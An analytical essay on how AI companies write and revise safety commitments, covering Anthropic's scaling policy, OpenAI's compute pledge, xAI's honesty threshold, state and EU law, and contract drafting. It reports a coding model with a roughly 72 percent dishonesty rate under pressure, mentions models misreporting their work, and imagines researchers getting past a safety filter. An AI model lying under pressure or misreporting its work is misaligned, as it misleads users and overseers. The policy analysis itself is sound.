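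The judgement was close. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version it reviewed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

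A promise to stop for years would have been hard to apply to that evidence. The threshold was 2 and the estimate was 1.97, so the decision could have depended on how someone measured a benchmark. This supports Karnofsky's complaint about ambiguous thresholds. He also predicted that Anthropic would be more candid once a finding no longer triggered a pause. That looks more plausible after November, because the company declared the threshold met before it had to.

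But the declaration constrained Anthropic much less than it would have a year earlier. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, a similar finding would have required a pause or slowdown unless Anthropic had the safeguards or used its escape clause. Zinner found no announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It appeared in a document for investors, who can sue a company that misleads them, so Anthropic may have been candid as much because of securities law as because of the new RSP. Outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic kept them confidential.

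Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment. The company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

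The RSP does not appear to have required this delay. Like OpenAI's pauses earlier in 2026, the delay shows that a company can slow down on its own, at least for a few weeks. It did not stop Anthropic's shares from rising about 7 percent that morning, although other news in the same essay may have moved the price. Six weeks is still far less than the years Karnofsky thought it might take to build security that could withstand state attackers.

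Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company's own wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one he recommends for the industry. Version 3.0 made the same distinction official, separating what the company does alone from what it recommends for everyone.

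These steps have not won back all of Anthropic's former supporters. Just before the company's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the debut. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies that helped to create it. The protesters were mainly concerned about AI systems that build their own successors, so the revision of the RSP can explain only part of the split.

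### OpenAI's computing promise and its rivals clause

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The promise was unusually specific for a safety pledge, and it gave researchers a reason to join.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never given it the promised amount.

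The wording made the promise difficult to enforce. OpenAI had promised only a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, which would be 2 percent of its total if that total later grew tenfold. It also set no yearly minimum, so when the team broke up, the company could still say it had more than three years left to deliver. An annual minimum, checked by someone independent of the research budget, would have exposed a shortfall within a year.

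The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

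These conditions make the clause much better than a general right to match the competition. A careless rival with a weak model, for instance, wouldn't justify weaker safeguards. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met most of the conditions, probably during a race. The clause could also help weaker safeguards spread from company to company. Suppose one developer cuts its safeguards from 100 to 40 on some scale, and OpenAI responds by lowering its own to 60. A third company with a similar clause could then cite them both and settle at 50. The public would be less protected than before, even though OpenAI and the third company would both still have stronger safeguards than the first developer.

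Anthropic has a clause that could instead raise its standards. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a more effective safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard. A company that adopts both kinds of clause can raise or lower its standards depending on what its rivals do.

### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI chose a number that anyone could check. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it set a condition for releasing a model: a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. A model could therefore lie in almost half of these situations and still pass.

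Eight days later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. In the model card, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of about 72 percent. It argued that the rate was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

The argument has some merit, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. But a programming model that misreports what it has done can still cause damage, and xAI's threshold had no published exception for specialised models. xAI could have written one into the framework a week earlier. By explaining the exception only after a model had failed, it made the threshold look optional. To its credit, xAI published the score, and outsiders could see the breach only because it did.

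### Grading the White House commitments

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often companies keep their safety promises. In a broader study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the commitments that 16 companies made between July 2023 and July 2024. They broke eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

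The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, although it had by then disbanded a team to which it had promised computing power. OpenAI had made that promise by itself, and it wasn't one of the eight shared commitments being scored, so disbanding the team didn't lower its score.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Since the researchers counted only public evidence, a company that scored zero may still protect its weights without disclosing how. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but a company could name the standard it follows or the auditor who checked it without helping a thief. The original commitments didn't include such disclosures, so customers and governments couldn't tell which companies protected their weights well.

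### When a published framework becomes law

Legislators have started to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and banned them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models by following a code of practice, which also requires a safety framework.

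| Law | What the company must do | If it wants to weaken its framework | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Also define what risk is acceptable and hold back models that exceed it | Give the EU's AI Office the new version | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

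California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety policies they publish but lets them decide what those policies say. If Anthropic had revised the RSP under this law, it could have dropped the implied pause by publishing a justification, which it did anyway. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's.

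The EU goes further because its code sets some minimum content for the framework. A signatory has to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and can't just describe its procedures and then release the model whatever the results. The fines are also large enough to matter. Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion at the pace of its sales in the first half of 2026. However, Meta refused to sign the code, and a company that doesn't sign can try to comply with the AI Act in some other way.

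There has been little enforcement so far. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026. In California, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated "High" for hacking ability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

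The dispute shows why a lawyer might advise a company to make its framework vaguer, as it can with its advertising. SB 53 has no minimum standard that would stop a company from promising only to "consider appropriate safeguards".

Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, while the RSP remains a voluntary policy. This lets it publish ambitious goals without making each one a legal obligation. It also means the company may not be legally bound by its boldest promises, although California's ban on false statements could still apply if the company misdescribed how well it was keeping them.

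SB 53 probably didn't cause Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its safety policy came out eight weeks after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had started arguing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the bill. Nobody has yet measured whether enforcing SB 53 or consumer protection law makes companies promise less.

Weaker promises could also lead to weaker laws. Karnofsky noticed that policymakers are much more willing to require something that AI companies already do than something none of them has tried. If companies respond to the first laws by removing everything demanding from their frameworks, lawmakers will have fewer working examples to copy when they write the next one.

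## Writing commitments that leave room to act

xAI explained its exception only after a model had failed the honesty threshold, and Anthropic gave up an implied promise to pause that it no longer expected to keep. Both companies might have made more durable promises if they had decided at the start what would happen under pressure. People who draft contracts have several devices for this, and each tends to fail in its own way.

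### Drafting devices and how they fail

A safety exception lets a company act on a danger despite its commitment, for a reason the other side accepted in advance. The exception fails when nobody has defined safety. OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement clauses mention safety or security without saying how serious a problem must be, and a company can find a security argument against almost any old software. Listing the harms that count, such as deaths or the theft of customers' data, narrows the exception. The list will miss some dangers, so it also needs to cover other harms that are similarly serious.

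Instead of promising to keep a product available, a company can promise notice before withdrawing it, which gives customers time to switch. This is risky without a safety exception, because the company would have to keep offering a dangerous product until the notice period ended. The period should also match the time customers need. Six months is longer than necessary for a hotel that can switch models in two weeks, but too short for a hospital that needs a year to test a replacement.

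A promise with an expiry date ends automatically unless the company renews it. If a company promises developers access for one year and renews the promise once, they get the same two years as under a two-year promise, and the company can reconsider halfway. However, developers can't count on the second year when they decide what to build, and after several routine renewals they may stop noticing the date. Expiry dates suit promises of access much better than safety pledges, because a company that wants to escape a safety pledge can quietly let it lapse.

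A company that fears losing business to careless rivals can make its promise conditional on what they do. But then one rival that refuses to commit can release every other company from its promise. The same worry applies to the escape clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A drafter can limit the damage by including minimum requirements that apply whatever rivals do.

A company that promises a process instead of an outcome commits only to work it controls. For example, it could promise to publish a comparison of the old and new models before it retires the old one. It can publish that comparison and still miss the danger, so it should also name in the promise the result that would change its decision.

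Staged release is useful before a permanent step such as publishing weights. The company first offers the model on its own servers, then perhaps to selected researchers, and publishes the weights only if it finds no serious problems. However, small trials miss rare faults, and a company that has already announced the date of the last stage will find it awkward to act on what it learns in the earlier ones.

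The company can also let an outside body decide whether an exception applies. Customers will trust that body's judgement more than the company's, but outsiders may be slow or lack technical knowledge. If the company chooses them, pays them and can replace them, they also have a reason to side with the company. Slowness is the easiest of these problems to solve, because the company can act first and let the outsiders review the decision afterwards.

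### When the exception leaves no promise

Suppose a company promises to keep a model available for two years "unless safety requires otherwise", and nobody else can challenge its judgement of what safety requires. If it later wants to save money, it can retire the model early and call that a safety measure. The promise therefore gives developers little more than a statement of the company's current intentions.

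Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the company free to do as it likes. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential 1981 summary of American law, treats words that leave performance "entirely optional" as no promise at all. The other side is then usually not bound either, because it got nothing in exchange for its own promise. A developer who had agreed to a minimum spend might escape it on this ground, but only if the company had given nothing else of value in return.

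When a promise depends on one party's judgment, courts often make it binding by requiring that party to judge honestly. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could arrange leases that he found satisfactory. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, since he alone would judge the leases. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because he had to judge them in good faith. A contract that lets an AI company alone decide when a safety exception applies would probably be binding for the same reason. But a customer who suspected a pretext would have to show that the company didn't believe its stated safety concern, and most of the evidence would be in the company's files.

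Courts have been stricter when a company can change its terms whenever it likes. The video rental chain Blockbuster reserved the right to change its online terms at any time, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas found that clause illusory because Blockbuster could have changed it even for disputes that had already arisen. But in *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court had upheld an arbitration programme under which the employer had to give ten days' notice before ending it and couldn't change the rules for disputes it already knew about.

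An open-ended promise is easier to withdraw than one with an end date. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992 to gain flexibility, although no such change had occurred. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed this because the policy had no fixed end and had lasted a reasonable time, and because the company had given reasonable notice and left alone the benefits that managers had already earned. An AI company that promises to support a model "as long as developers need it" may therefore have promised less than one that names a year.

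European consumers have more protection. Under the European Union's 2019 directive on digital content, a company can change a continuing digital service beyond what the contract requires only if the contract gives a valid reason and the change costs the consumer nothing extra. If the change leaves consumers more than slightly worse off, they can generally cancel free of charge within 30 days. The directive doesn't protect a hotel chain, because it buys as a business.

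Contract law requires little of a promise before treating it as binding. Ten days' notice or a duty of honesty may be enough, but neither helps a developer much if they need four months to rebuild a product.

### A two-year promise, rewritten

"This model will stay available for two years" doesn't settle whether the company may change the weights, add filters or withdraw the model in an emergency. An invented replacement could read:

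1. The company will keep this snapshot available to existing API customers, with the same weights, until 31 December 2028. It may change filters and usage limits outside the model when safety requires it.
2. It will not withdraw the snapshot early to save money, free servers or promote another model. By 30 June 2028 it will announce whether it will extend the date.
3. The head of safety, or a named deputy, may suspend some or all uses at once. This requires written evidence that continued use could plausibly cause death, serious injury or comparable damage, and that a narrower measure would not be enough.
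4. The company will warn customers as early as the danger allows, and at the latest within an hour of the suspension. It will offer a substitute model if it has a suitable one.
5. Within seven days it will publish what it found, which narrower measures it considered and who made the decision. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but must show them to the reviewers.
6. Three outside reviewers will decide within 14 days whether the evidence met the test. Customers choose one, an independent evaluator of AI models chooses another, and those two choose the third.
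7. If the reviewers agree with the company, each customer gets back anything prepaid, plus one month's fees. If they disagree, the company must either restore the model within a week and pay two months' fees, or keep it off and pay the fees for every month left in the term.

The reviewers decide only what the company owes. They can't order the company to run a model it believes is dangerous, and the company doesn't need their permission to switch one off. The head of safety's pay shouldn't depend on sales, or decisions under clause 3 could become commercial ones.

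Customers get a payment even after a justified withdrawal, because they lose a working product through no fault of their own. The payment is small so that the company won't hesitate to withdraw the product in an emergency. American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss, so the parties should base these sums on customers' actual costs of switching products. A lawyer would have to check that the larger sums are defensible.

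### Three events

Suppose researchers discover on a Saturday that the snapshot will give working instructions for making a pathogen. The company first adds a filter for biology requests, which clause 1 permits without a suspension, so hotels can keep sorting their email. By evening the researchers have got past the filter, so the head of safety suspends the whole snapshot and warns customers. Some booking assistants stop working that night. The reviewers will probably agree with the suspension, and the customers get one month's fees and a substitute model to test.

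Suppose nothing is wrong with the snapshot, but the company wants to use its servers for a newer model. Customers pay $4 million a month for the snapshot, 12 months remain, and the newer model would earn $6 million a month on the same servers. Withdrawing the snapshot early would therefore gain the company $24 million. Clause 2 prohibits this, although the company can still offer customers enough credit that they agree to move. Its only other way to withdraw the snapshot early is to invent a safety reason.

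| Result of a false safety claim | Company pays | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept it | $4 million | $20 million gain |
| Reviewers reject it, company restores the model | $8 million | $8 million loss |
| Reviewers reject it, company keeps the model off | $48 million | $24 million loss |

The bluff is profitable unless the reviewers would catch it at least 71 percent of the time, ignoring any gain during the review. Raising the payment after a rejection from two months' fees to four lowers that threshold to 56 percent.

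A higher payment also discourages honest caution, which matters most when experts disagree about a risk. Suppose the company's own study suggests that a companion app built on the snapshot makes lonely people worse off, while outside researchers think unhappy people simply use the app more. The company can start with filters that send emotional conversations to another model. If it still thinks a suspension is necessary and sees a 40 percent chance the reviewers will disagree, its expected payment is $5.6 million under the original terms and $8.8 million under the stricter ones. Better reviewers would help more than bigger penalties, because they would catch more bluffs without making honest mistakes more expensive.

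The hardest case is when a company loses the review but is still convinced the model is dangerous. It can keep the model off, but that costs $48 million, and a company that bears little of the harm may decide to restore the model. The contract could reduce this risk by letting the company return to the reviewers with new evidence, though the reviewers could still be wrong.

### Promises that companies make together

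A review panel can reassure customers, but it doesn't stop rivals from gaining ground on a company that slows down alone. Companies that fear this can make the same promise at the same time. If the pledge requires every company to join, a single refusal blocks it. Suppose six companies would each accept with a probability of 80 percent, independently. All six would accept only 26 percent of the time. A pledge that needs only five signatories would take effect 66 percent of the time, though the sixth company may profit from staying out.

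Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can resemble a cartel. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Congress had already written the antitrust bill the AI companies had asked for, but in September the House was preparing to vote on their power bills instead. When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told him to go ahead and to stop pretending he needed permission. Sacks was right that Anthropic could slow down by itself, but that doesn't address its worry about being overtaken.

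The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 was a cautious collective promise by AI companies ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Basu, it calls for the companies to have four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent directors, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

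The accord had no deadlines until December, when the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

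These promises are about process, and outsiders can easily check some of them, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. A shared deadline also means that no signatory has to bear the expense alone. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the dated commitments makes a release depend on what the auditor finds, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model.

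### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His November essay outlined a five-part law, which Parekh describes in detail.

Companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they sold it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could block both training runs and releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as examiners do at banks. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days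 before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. An agency would hold back models that reached dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards.

Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for shared limits the same day, but Parekh notes that they specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

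Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that delaying its next model let the company move staff to security work, who found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to the article, Anthropic's own 14-day wait differs from the one Amodei recommends because of competitive and investor pressure. A legal requirement would ease the competitive pressure, at least among American companies.

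Even the longer wait may delay superintelligence less than it seems to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Researchers lose little because they keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but they fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

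Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

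The objection depends heavily on whom the law would cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier proposal, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Most startups would be exempt. But in October, Sacks warned that an Anthropic-written bill with the same computing threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

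He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $3 million in eight years, and many more companies could afford one. Keeping the company-size test would protect smaller companies, and an expiry date on the threshold would force Congress to reconsider it.

Amodei's plan also includes terms that a company seeking protection would not normally want, such as continued liability and a government power to stop the company's training runs, but Anthropic is still not a neutral author. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) favours regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators could follow that advice and still use some of Amodei's ideas if people outside the companies set the thresholds and chose the testers.

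Other critics think the plan requires too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the US government to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right about how long the work will take, even a law that binds every American company would not remove the country's fear of slowing down alone.
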